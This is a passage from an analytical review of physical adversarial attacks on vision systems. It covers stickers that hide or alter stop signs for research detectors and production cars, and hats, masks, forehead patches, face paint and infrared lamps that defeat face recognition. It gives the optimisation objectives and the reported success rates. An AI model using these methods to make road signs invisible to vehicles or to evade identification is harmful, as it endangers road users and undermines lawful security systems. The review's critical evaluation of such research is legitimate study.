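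These results showed that changing the viewpoint does not by itself defeat an attack. They are weaker evidence about a car's approach, because they covered a narrow range of distances. The flat images varied in size between 0.9 and 1.4 times the original, a factor of about 1.6, and the simulated camera distance for the solid objects varied by a factor of 1.2, whereas the two distances at which Lu and colleagues photographed their prints differed by a factor of three. Athalye and colleagues noted that EOT is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and that a wider range generally needs a more visible change.

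### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, went much further in distance. They thought that simulated transformations alone could miss physical effects, so they also photographed real signs from different distances and angles and optimised over those photographs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, solves

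minimise λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*) ]

where δ is the pattern, M a mask that confines it to chosen parts of the sign and xᵢ one of the photographs. Tᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to fit the sign in that photograph. J is low when the classifier f gives the wanted label y*, and NPS is the printability score from the eyeglass attack. To place the mask, the team first let the pattern cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. This showed which areas mattered most to the classifier, and the stickers went there.

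The team ran white-box attacks on two sign classifiers it had trained. In stationary tests, the camera stood at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away. A subtly altered poster and a set of black and white stickers each made the first classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit at all 15 positions. Stickers shaped like graffiti succeeded at 10, and all five failures were at 5 or 10 feet. Against the second classifier, stickers succeeded at 12 positions, and all three failures were at an oblique angle. Success did not decline with distance within this range.

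For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone in a car, started recording about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign and drove past it at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in 100% of these frames, and the stickers in 84.8% against the first classifier and 87.5% against the second. The first classifier had recognised the unaltered sign in every sampled frame, so the pattern clearly caused the errors. The sample was small, though, since the approach takes under nine seconds at a steady 20 mph and yields about 26 sampled frames at an ordinary 30 frames per second.

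A majority vote would not have helped here, because most frames were misclassified. Lu and colleagues' argument for voting depends on the attack working only briefly, but the RP2 attack worked for most of the car's approach to the sign. Their findings on single-view perturbations still held, but no longer supported their broader reassurance.

Eykholt and colleagues simplified the car's task by cropping every frame to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they used random crops that still contained most of the sign, one classifier gave the attacker's label in 70% of cases and any wrong label in 90%, while the other did so in 60% and 100%. Inexact cropping therefore made many targeted attacks fail, but the classifiers still seldom identified the sign correctly.

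### Finding the sign as well as naming it

Lu's group addressed the cropping in October, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran the stickered signs through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then labels them. Neither was fooled. A detector has to find its own box around the sign, and it can't place the box very precisely, so a pattern has to work despite shifts of the box as well as changes in distance, angle and light. The group wrote that there was no evidence that such patterns existed. By December, three of its members had made such patterns, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), although these needed large and obvious changes to the sign.

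Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to the same problem. The version of YOLO they attacked divides a frame into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. It reports a stop sign if any box gives a high enough probability of one. The new loss was therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box, which the optimisation reduced until it fell below the detection threshold. The team also moved and resized the sign within simulated scenes so that the pattern would work wherever it appeared in the frame.

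In video recorded up to about 30 feet away, the poster hid the sign from YOLO in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Stickers hid it in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The poster had not been optimised for Faster R-CNN, but it hid the sign from that detector in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors. As with the near-infrared eyeglass frames, physical conditions weakened the transferred attack more than the attack on the original model.

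*ShapeShifter* (2018) reported a physical attack on Faster R-CNN that used posters with clearly visible patterns. A person would probably notice the patterns, but would still read the sign correctly.

By the middle of 2018, researchers had refuted the claim that no printed pattern could fool a detector from many viewpoints, but much of the caution behind it remained reasonable. The successful patterns were large and visible, and they worked best on the model they were made for. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to future work, and nobody in this exchange had tested the recognition system of a car on the market.

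### Production cars on a test track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues reported the first such test in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They worked for Harman, a supplier of car electronics, and attacked speed-limit signs because most commercial systems then recognised only those. The car was a black box to them, so they optimised patterns on their own classifiers and relied on transfer between models. They used only shades of grey, which made the changes look more like weathering.

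The team expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer, and printing hundreds at full size would have been costly. They therefore displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 m at various angles and fed the pictures to a second classifier. About 100 candidates misled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it recognised the clean sign. The team picked a subset of these by hand, printed the signs and placed them around a test track among clean ones.

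The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h in changing daylight. About 40% of the printed adversarial signs fooled it, and those signs worked on almost every lap, which is strong evidence that the patterns caused the errors rather than chance. The figure is a share of signs, not of frames or passes. The signs tested had already passed a demanding selection. An attacker can select signs in the same way, so the figure fairly measures what effort can achieve, but signs taken straight from the optimiser should not be expected to reach 40%.

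The success rate also depends on how outcomes are scored. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the car displayed the attacker's speed limit or if the recognition system froze for about a minute, which unexpectedly happened with some signs. They counted it as a failure if the car showed no limit, because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a reasonable response. A study of hiding attacks would count that outcome as a success.

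Most later tests on commercial cars used only one vehicle. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a test on a Tesla Model X that put a translucent patch on the camera instead of a pattern on the sign. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested an unnamed car model, and a 2024 study by Sato and colleagues tried to make a Tesla detect signs that were not there.

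### Thirty combinations, two successes

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2025, reports the broadest of these tests. The researchers tested four cars of model year 2023 or 2024. They list five possible models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't reveal which four they used. One car displayed only stop signs, two displayed only speed limits and one displayed both, so there were five functions to attack.

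The team tried to hide signs with three attacks that had shown some physical transfer between research models: the 2018 version of RP2, *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and the attack by Jia and colleagues. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three and checked them against the published success rates. They optimised each attack on two research detectors, which gave six patterns for each of the five functions, or 30 combinations. They drove past each pattern three times. An attack succeeded in a run if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it. All five functions displayed the unaltered signs every time.

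Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the rest failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, but none of the six patterns made for the speed limit sign stopped that car from displaying the limit. The attack by Jia and colleagues had worked on a commercial car in their own study but did not work on any of these four cars.

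"100% success" here means three successes in three runs. That is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures are compatible with a rate as high as 63% (one-sided 95% limits). The 84 failed runs make a high overall success rate very unlikely, but comparisons between patterns are weak. Wang and colleagues acknowledged the small number of runs and explained that the daylight would have changed during a longer test. Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of US cars with sign recognition is generous, because it includes the total sales of all five brands, although they tested one model from each of four of them.

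The low rate is consistent with the 40% from 2019. Morgulis and colleagues tried to make a car misread a speed-limit sign, which might well happen even with a sign that the car would always detect. They also printed only the best candidates from a large pool. Wang and colleagues tried to keep cars from detecting signs at all, and did not filter their patterns in this way.

### Signs that a car remembers

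Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory contributed to the low rate. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. All three read speed limits and displayed the limit when they passed the spot. One of these also read stop signs, and it kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed. The fourth car, which read only stop signs, did not retain the sign. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds of losing it, but the systems in the other three cars appear to store a sign with its position and discard it once the car has gone by.

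Sign memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to invent a false one. To hide a sign, the attacker has to prevent every detection that lasts long enough to be stored, whereas inventing one takes only a single such detection. Suppose an attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other. Its average success over frames is 50% for either purpose, but with sign memory, hiding always fails and inventing always succeeds. As before, success in single frames differs from success over a whole pass, but here the car's designers have set the rule that connects the two.

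Wang and colleagues built two system-level metrics on this idea. They divide the distance d over which the model would normally detect the sign into n equal stretches and measure the share of frames fᵢ in which the attack succeeds in each. A car at speed v that needs t seconds to store a detection has d/(vt) opportunities to do so. The estimated chances of success over the whole approach are then

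SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)) for hiding a sign

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)) for making one appear

where ∏ multiplies the values for all n stretches. With five opportunities and a success rate of 50% at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the chance of inventing one is about 97%.

The team applied the hiding metric to white-box attacks on research detectors, using printed stop signs outdoors. Every row below except the last gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

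| Distance | RP2 | Zhao and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 m, and most of its failures occurred within 15 m, where the sign covers far more pixels. Lu and colleagues had expected the reverse, with correct detections from afar and an attack that might work only close up. Near frames can be the hardest for a hiding attack, and if the car remembers signs it has detected, detection during a single stretch of those frames is enough to defeat the attack.

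However, the SysHA values depend heavily on t. The memory experiment showed that a one-second view is long enough to store a sign, but it did not test shorter views. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, the table's figures for the attack by Zhao and colleagues give a SysHA of about 70% if t is one second and about 0.1% if it is 0.05 seconds. The formula also treats successive opportunities as independent, which makes hiding look harder than it is, as with the frames of a walking person. The direction of the effect is clear, but 45.1% is not a reliable prediction for any particular car.

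Speed similarly affects the commercial tests. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 m from the sign. Covering that distance takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph and less than 4 at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of working in each second, the metric gives a 9% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and 67% at 30 mph. The tests may therefore have underestimated how well these attacks work at normal speeds, at least on cars that store signs.

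Memory also cannot fully explain the low success rate. The car without memory displayed the stop sign despite all six patterns, and the only car that two patterns fooled did remember signs. Even the car without memory had many chances to recognize the stop sign, because the test would have counted any display of it before the car reached the sign as a failed attack. Poor transfer from research detectors to unknown commercial models may explain as much of the low rate as memory does.

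Invented signs look more threatening by these metrics. In the white-box setting, the attacks by Zhao and colleagues had an estimated success rate of 87.6% for inventing a sign, about twice the rate for hiding one. When Wang and colleagues transferred the attacks to six other research models, the rates were 64.2% for inventing a sign and 12.4% for hiding one. They did not try to invent signs on the four commercial cars they tested, so there is least evidence from commercial cars for the kind of attack that memory should help most.

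Some attacks make a car's classifier mistake one sign for another, such as the 2017 attack that made it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. When such an attack has to work depends on how the car stores labels, which outsiders cannot see. If the car keeps the first label it stores, the attack has to work while the sign is still far away, but if later labels replace earlier ones, a speed-limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign.

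### Whether a missed sign becomes a missed stop

An attack that changes what a car displays may not change how it drives. A driving system also tracks objects over time, plans a path and controls the car, and each control decision changes what the camera sees next. Several of the same researchers had already studied these later steps in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They evaluated three hiding attacks on four detectors together with these other components, and judged success by outcomes such as collisions instead of missed detections. They found limitations that kept the earlier attacks from strongly affecting the whole system, and designed a new attack, SysAdv, around the car's behaviour. SysAdv shows that hiding attacks can in principle cause harm despite the later components. But Wang and colleagues list no test of it on a commercial car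 and no demonstration that it transfers to other models, so it is little evidence of what an outsider could do to a car on sale.

A more basic objection is that an attacker does not need an optimised pattern to remove a stop sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) pointed out that covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down takes much less effort and expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The objection is strongest against hiding attacks. Stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for months, whereas a bag is conspicuous and someone will probably remove it, but a car that handles a missing sign safely is protected from both.

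The paper extends the argument to false signs, noting that pedestrians sometimes wear shirts printed with road signs. False signs are harder to design for than missing ones. A car can slow down at any junction where a stop sign might be missing, but it cannot safely ignore every unexpected stop sign, because some will be real.

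## Stickers and masks on faces that move away from the camera

By 2019 researchers had moved on to attacking embedding models such as ArcFace with larger patterns, worn on a hat, the forehead, the cheeks or a fabric mask. They relaxed the test conditions more slowly. Many subjects still sat or stood within arm's length of the camera, and few walked.

### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *ADVHAT*, printed a coloured rectangle on an ordinary printer and stuck it to the front of a hat. The attack was white-box, against a public ArcFace model. Paper on a forehead curves, so their program bent the sticker into a parabola and tilted it, and it changed the bend and the tilt slightly at every step. It then pasted the sticker onto a large photograph and shrank the result to ArcFace's 112 pixels, as a real system would. The search minimised

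cos(e_x, e_a) + λ · TV(x)

where e_x is the embedding of the photograph with the sticker, e_a the embedding of an ordinary photograph of the same person, TV(x) the total variation of the sticker and λ a small weight. Komkov and Petiushko left out the printability score used for the eyeglass frames, because it made no difference in their experiments. When they let the program move the sticker, it always slid down towards the eyes. The finished patterns look rather like raised eyebrows, which may be a feature that the model relies on to tell people apart.

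The researchers reported similarity scores rather than a success rate, because a success rate would depend on the operator's threshold. For ArcFace, they noted, the threshold rises from 0.328 at a false acceptance rate of one in ten to 0.823 at one in 1,000. Readers can compare the reported scores with any threshold.

Ten people aged 5 to 36 wore the stickers, facing the camera in even light. For nine of them, the similarity to their own photograph ended below 0.2, which is under every threshold in that range. The similarity usually dropped by more than 0.5. The two smaller drops were for children under ten, who had started from a lower similarity. In almost every case, at least one of 1,000 strangers scored higher than the wearer's own photograph.

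The starting similarity values came from photographs of people wearing the hat without a sticker. Komkov and Petiushko also photographed everyone with a blank white sticker, but only to work out how it sat on the hat, and they did not report similarity values for those photographs. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in similarity came from the pattern and how much from covering the forehead with paper.

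Four of the ten people then repeated the test with the same stickers in eight head positions and three kinds of light. Similarity rose but stayed well below its level with the bare hat. It stayed under 0.2 when the wearer leaned forward, which turned more of the sticker towards the lens, and rose as the head came up. A ceiling camera captures more of a hat than one at eye level, so a sticker on a hat may suit that viewpoint better than a pattern lower on the face. Komkov and Petiushko did not vary the distance, and they called four people too few for firm conclusions. The stickers also had a weaker effect on other face models.

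### Half a metre from the lens

In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) varied the distance to the camera, but only between 30 and 70 cm. Their white-box attack, FaceAdv, uses a generator network to design three small stickers at a time for places such as the brow ridges, the bridge of the nose and the folds beside the mouth. During training, the program drew the stickers onto a 3D reconstruction of the wearer's face and matched them to the light in the photograph. The team tested three embedding models, but added to each a classifier with a fixed list of names, as in the 2016 eyeglass tests. Ten students acted as attackers, each with three randomly chosen people to impersonate.

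| Model | Goal | 30 cm | 50 cm | 70 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Dodging | 87.50% | 75.00% | 37.50% |
| CosFace | Dodging | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FaceNet | Dodging | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace | Impersonation | 4.17% | 4.17% | 8.33% |
| CosFace | Impersonation | 29.17% | 29.17% | 29.17% |
| FaceNet | Impersonation | 45.83% | 54.17% | 33.33% |

Shen and colleagues' conclusion that the stickers work stably across these distances holds for dodging CosFace and FaceNet, but the dodging rate against ArcFace fell by more than half within 40 cm. A shortage of pixels is unlikely to have caused this drop, because the idealised camera described earlier gives a face at 70 cm about 220 pixels, twice what ArcFace takes as input.

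The fall may be partly chance, because the sample was probably smaller than it looks. Shen and colleagues describe each rate as a share of video frames, with about 110 frames per volunteer. But nearly all their dodging rates are multiples of 1/8 and nearly all their impersonation rates are multiples of 1/24, which would be unlikely if the rates came from a thousand or more frames. The rates fit a count of eight people much better, with three targets each for impersonation. If so, seven of the eight people dodged ArcFace at 30 cm and three did at 70 cm.

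The stickers for ArcFace sat mainly on the left side of the face. When the wearers turned their heads 20 degrees so that this side faced the camera, the impersonation rate rose from 4% to 29%. When they turned the other way, it fell to zero. For comparison, the team also rebuilt the generated eyeglass frames from 2019. These let wearers dodge the three newer models in 50 to 62.5% of cases but never produced a successful impersonation.

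People don't repeat head movements exactly, so Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, moved the camera instead. Ten people sat 50 cm from a camera that moved along a cross-shaped rail, covering 5 degrees to either side and 2 degrees up and down. Each wore a printed forehead sticker measuring 13 by 5.8 cm. For the wider tests, the team filmed at three light levels and with happy, sad and open-mouthed expressions, and took about 35 frames from each video. This setup allows a fair comparison between attacks, but only over a very narrow range of views.

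The team first printed and photographed a colour chart, so that its program could predict how each colour would look to the camera. It also changed how the optimisation treats simulated views. Ordinary EOT gives every view the same weight, whereas here view i received the weight

pᵢ = 1 − Lᵢ/λ

or zero if that came out negative. Lᵢ is the loss for the view, which is low when the attack already works there, and λ rises as the search proceeds. With λ at 0.5, a view with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.8 and one with a loss of 0.4 has a weight of 0.2. Once λ reaches 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.6. The search thus settles the easy views first and takes on the hard ones later.

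For dodging, the stickers lowered the average similarity to the wearer's own photograph from 0.92 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 for a rebuilt version of the hat attack. For impersonation, they raised the average similarity to the target from 0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the rebuilt hat attack. Based on each person's average score, nine of the ten dodgers and three of the ten impersonators would have succeeded at *City Sentinel*'s threshold of 0.35. At *Drishti*'s threshold of 0.72, all ten dodgers and none of the impersonators would have succeeded.

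In the same data, similarity also varied without any attack. One volunteer with no sticker scored 0.83 with a neutral face and 0.66 with a sad one, so *Drishti* would have missed that person in the second case. The attacks transferred modestly between models. Impersonation stickers made for ArcFace raised the average similarity by 0.21 on ArcFace itself, but by only 0.08 to 0.12 on three other models. Zheng and colleagues judged the performance of such attacks still far from satisfactory, even though they had not tried to make the stickers inconspicuous.

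### Thirty people in a corridor

The pandemic made face masks common, which gave attackers a large surface to print on without arousing suspicion. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) covers a fabric face mask with an adversarial pattern and uses the same pattern for every wearer. The attack optimises the pattern on 500 photographs of 100 people, who need not include the attackers.

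To fit the mask to a photograph, the program locates the facial landmarks and reconstructs the face in three dimensions. It unfolds the face and the mask into flat maps, combines them and folds the result back, so the mask bends over the nose and turns with the head. Small random shifts, rotations and changes of brightness, contrast and noise simulate a badly fitted mask and a poor camera. Every step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how each pixel of the mask affects the final similarity. The search then lowers the average similarity between the masked faces and the stored embeddings, with a total variation penalty on the pattern. Zolfi and colleagues did not simulate creases, because a worn mask keeps its shape much better than a shirt.

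The optimised pattern resembled the lower half of a man's face, even when the team used only photographs of women. Any printed face might therefore have had the same effect, so the team made control masks with the lower half of an ordinary male face and an ordinary female face. The other controls were a mask in random colours and a standard blue disposable mask.

For the physical test, a network camera filmed a long corridor, whose length the paper does not give. Software detected and aligned each face, then passed it to an ArcFace model. The live attack was white-box because the team had optimised the pattern on this same model. The threshold was 0.38, chosen for a false acceptance rate of 1% on faces with digitally added masks. The stored embeddings combined bare photographs with digitally masked ones, which helps a recogniser recognise masked faces. A person counted as identified only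 if at least seven frames in a window of ten matched.

Fifteen men and fifteen women each walked the corridor seven times: once without a mask, once with each of the four control masks, once with the adversarial pattern on fabric and once with it on paper. The percentages below are shares of the frames in which the software found a face.

| Worn on the walk | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83% |
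| Random colours | 54.76% |
| Blue disposable mask | 53.04% |
| Printed male face | 30.85% |
| Printed female face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial pattern, fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial pattern, paper | 4.61% |

Covering the mouth and nose lowered the recogniser's performance by about 20 percentage points, whether the cover was plain blue or full of random colours. A printed face, which required no optimisation, lowered it by roughly another 24 points, about half the gap between the blue mask and the adversarial fabric mask.

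Counting people instead of frames gives a very different result. The system identified one of the 30 wearers of the adversarial fabric mask (3.34%), but at least 25 of the 30 with each control mask. One of those controls, the printed female face, hid its wearers in 72% of frames but failed to hide most of them over a whole walk. If frames were independent, a 28% chance of recognition per frame would produce seven matches in a given window of ten less than 1% of the time. The matches must have come in runs, perhaps when the wearer was nearest the camera. Counting only frames could have made the printed face look like a fairly successful attack.

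This makes the result for the adversarial mask much stronger evidence than the same rate measured over frames would be. Thirty people is still a small sample, and one identification in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15% (one-sided 95% limit). Zolfi and colleagues also compared the recorded faces with embeddings from other models and found similar effects, but all the models in their study are ResNets trained in related ways. Even among these, the effect depended on how closely the tested network matched the one the mask was made for. In digital tests, a mask made for a 100-layer ArcFace network lowered the average similarity to about 0.17 to 0.18 on versions with 34 and 50 layers, but only to 0.28 on one with 18.

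The team also found a simple defence, which was to have software draw a standard blue mask over the adversarial one in the recorded frames before recognition. This raised the share of frames recognised from 5.72% to 57.3%, slightly more than the share for people who wore a real blue mask. The upper half of the face therefore still carried enough information to identify the wearer, but the adversarial pattern had been overriding it. An operator who expects such masks can remove most of their effect without retraining the recogniser.

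### Forehead patches and face paint

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a forehead patch made without access to a model's internals. The program starts with a blank grey strip, tries 32 random soft-edged blobs at each step and keeps the one that lowers the similarity score most. This takes 10,000 to 20,000 scores from an ArcFace model. To attack a street camera, someone would have to build the patch using their own model and hope it transfers to the camera's.

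In the physical test, ten people wearing the patch walked towards a camera in one-minute videos, indoors and in daylight, and moved their heads within a range of 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which was not used to optimise the patch, misidentified them in 92 to 99%. The study gives no distances and reports no comparison walks without the patch.

Its digital controls help to interpret the higher rate on FaceNet. On a standard photograph collection, a plain grey rectangle defeated ArcFace in 2.3% of comparisons and FaceNet in 15.9%. A strip copied from another person's forehead defeated ArcFace in 5.7% and FaceNet in 68.2%. The optimised pattern clearly matters against ArcFace, but FaceNet seems so sensitive to changes in the forehead that its high rate reflects this sensitivity more than transfer.

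The per-frame success rate against ArcFace is also close to that of the printed-face masks in the corridor, which left 69 to 72% of frames unrecognised. But most people wearing those masks could be identified over a whole walk. The comparison is rough because the two studies define errors differently, but a per-frame success rate near 70% does not show that a walker would escape a system that combines frames.

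Face paint is easier to wear through a crowd than a printed strip. *Adversarial Camouflage* uses painted stripes or chevrons at least a sixteenth as wide as the image, so that a person can apply them by hand in five to ten minutes. The team took 1,120 high-quality still photographs of 20 volunteers under consistent light, in five head poses and at two distances, which the paper does not give in metres. They then compared the photographs using ten face recognition models.

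| Paint | Average accuracy of ten models |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% |
| Optimised stripes in restricted colours | 82.8% |
| Optimised chevrons | 80.2% |

Random paint caused about a quarter as much loss as the best design, so most of the effect came from the optimisation. Results varied widely between models. With the chevrons, one version of FaceNet fell to 48.7%, while an 18-layer network of the type used with ArcFace stayed at 97.2% and three transformer models stayed above 90%. An attacker who did not know which model was in use could expect to be recognised anywhere from about half the time to nearly always.

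The team had first simulated the paint by using an image generator to add it to photographs. The chevrons cut average accuracy to 26.2% in the simulation, but only to 80.2% on real faces. Part of this gap may be because the simulation used more varied photographs, which are harder to match even without paint. The simulation predicted the ranking of the designs better than the size of their effect.

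Coarse paint should suit a distant camera better than fine print, though the study did not test this. If the image is about as wide as the face, the narrowest stripe allowed is roughly 1 cm wide, so a striped pattern repeats every 2 cm. With the idealised camera, each repeat spans four pixels at 5 m and two at 10 m, the minimum needed to record it.

### Cameras with unknown software

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked a commercial face-recognition camera as a black box. They optimised patterns on ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace together and displayed them on a phone that each volunteer held near their mouth. Each of the five volunteers had five personal patterns and tried each one five times. The camera failed to name the right person in 56% of cases when the optimisation penalised total variation and in 48% when it did not.

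Leonenkova and colleagues argued that smoothing is unnecessary on a phone screen, unlike on a printer. Their own camera results weakly suggest otherwise. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/25, which suggests that they counted 25 patterns per method instead of 125 attempts. If so, the difference is two patterns.

They also put the method from *Adversarial Mask* on the phone, where it succeeded in 28% of cases. A phone covers less of the face than a mask does, so this test does not repeat the corridor test, but it shows that a method which hid 29 of 30 people from the model it was made for can do far worse when both the surface and the recogniser change. The team reports that people remained recognisable behind a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, but gives no figures. Those figures matter as much as the attack rates, because the phone itself partly covers the mouth. The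 paper doesn't state the distance either, and a person holding a phone to his face in front of an access camera is not in the same situation as a passer-by.

In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked face detection, the step before recognition. They combined maps of where several public face detectors focus, then optimised cheek patches to draw that focus away from the face. Seventeen people tried the patches on four smartphones, a laptop and a surveillance camera that also measures body temperature, all with unknown software. Ma and colleagues report that the patches disabled face detection on these devices, even for people in hats or glasses, and improved on two earlier physical attacks.

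However, results from a single camera are limited evidence about surveillance in general. Cameras that check temperature usually stand at an entrance, where people come close and face the lens, so an attack's success there would not show that it works on someone crossing a hall.

### Whether an ordinary covering would do as well

In the corridor, an ordinary mask was clearly less effective than the optimised pattern, but that comparison applies to distances at which the recogniser works. In the indoor surveillance footage that Das and colleagues collected, more than a third of bare faces were matched to the wrong person. Any mask would have increased the errors, and the optimised pattern would have had fewer correct matches left to prevent.

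Suppose a recogniser identifies 90% of people in plain masks near the camera and 12% far away, and that an adversarial mask reduces these rates to 10% and 8%. The reduction due to the adversarial pattern then falls from 80 percentage points near the camera to 4 far away, even though the dodging rate, the share of wearers who are not identified, rises from 90% to 92%. Detecting this fall requires a control walk with a plain mask, with identifications counted separately at each distance.

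As a face moves away from the camera, the image of any pattern worn on it loses detail along with the face. Through the idealised camera, the 13 by 5.8 cm forehead sticker covers about 250 by 111 pixels at 50 cm, where Zheng and colleagues tested it, but only 25 by 11 at 5 m. The adversarial mask may lose less of its effect, because part of that effect seems to come from looking like another person's face, and the broad shapes of a mouth and chin remain visible at distances where fine texture does not. The distances at which an optimised pattern works better than a plain covering also depend on the camera's lens, and none of the studies with worn patterns measured them in metres beyond 70 cm.

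Researchers have tested worn patterns mostly at close range. The shortage of long-range tests matters less for someone trying to avoid recognition while walking up to the camera. Low resolution protects him in the far frames whatever he wears, and he is most exposed in the near ones. The difficult case is a sharp, long-range camera that captures enough detail for face recognition but blurs a pattern optimised at half a metre.

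A person who only wants to stay anonymous can also cover more of the face than a mask does. A hat, sunglasses and a scarf together hide the eyes and brows, which the blue mask left visible, and they work without any knowledge of the recogniser. *Adversarial Camouflage* acknowledges that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity than its paint. None of these studies tested such a combination on the same walk as an optimised pattern. The case for the pattern is stronger where masks are common but fuller coverings would attract attention, provided that people nearby do not notice the print. The 2025 forehead patch would not meet this condition, because its developers expect human observers to spot it.

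At very long range, a system may recognise a person by features other than the face. BRIAR, a US intelligence research programme on recognition from drones and from hundreds of metres away, combines the face with body shape and gait. Even an optimised sticker or mask changes neither body shape nor gait.

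## Projected and infrared light

Anyone nearby can see a printed pattern, even before and after its wearer passes the camera. An attacker who uses light instead can switch the pattern off, change it for the next target or use a wavelength that people cannot see. The limits of light, which printed patterns do not share, depend on how bright the surroundings are and whether the light falls on the subject or goes into the lens.

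### Why added light fades and ink does not

Ink reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it. If one printed area reflects 60% and its neighbour 20%, the first is three times as bright in a dim corridor and in a sunny street. A projector can only add light to what is already there. Where it lights one patch of skin and leaves the next patch alone, the ratio of their brightness is

contrast = (E_ambient + E_added) / E_ambient = 1 + E_added / E_ambient

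where E is the light falling on the skin, in lux. A lamp that adds 200 lux gives a contrast of 2.8 in a room at 110 lux but only 1.2 at 850 lux. Those are the two ends of the range in which Sharif and colleagues tested their printed frames in 2019.

Light from a small source also spreads out, so the amount that reaches each patch of skin falls with the square of the distance. A lamp that gives 800 lux on a face half a metre away gives 200 lux at 1 m, 50 at 2 m and 8 at 5 m. In a room at 200 lux, the contrast between lit and unlit skin drops from 5 to 2, 1.25 and 1.04. A projector with a fixed beam angle follows the same rule, because its picture grows as it moves back.

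The contrast between added and ambient light depends on the distance from the lamp to the face. The distance from the face to the camera does not affect it, because both kinds of light weaken by the same proportion along the way. A lamp on a hat brim therefore keeps its contrast at any camera distance, whereas a projector beside the camera loses contrast as the subject moves away. In both cases, the pattern covers fewer pixels at long range, as a printed pattern would.

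### Infrared lamps on a cap

Ordinary digital camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light. In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) fitted small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap, pointing at the wearer's face. The camera recorded the light as pale purple spots. The attacker supplies the infrared in this method, whereas Cohen and Sharif's printed frames relied on infrared from the camera's own lamps.

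A filter that blocks infrared would stop the attack. Zhou and colleagues considered this defence impractical, because surveillance cameras need infrared to see at night and every phone and notebook camera they tried was sensitive to it. But a camera can use a filter by day and remove it at night. With the filter removed, the attacker has to outshine any infrared lamps the camera has. Sunlight also contains plenty of infrared, and the team expected the attack to need more or stronger lamps outdoors.

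The team flooded the face with infrared to dodge recognition, without optimising a pattern. One experimenter turned his head as far as he could for five seconds, and the software found no face in any frame. The lamps must have caused most of this, since a detector would normally find at least the frontal views. But the test covered one short clip of one person, and the paper gives neither the distance to the camera nor a comparison clip with the lamps off.

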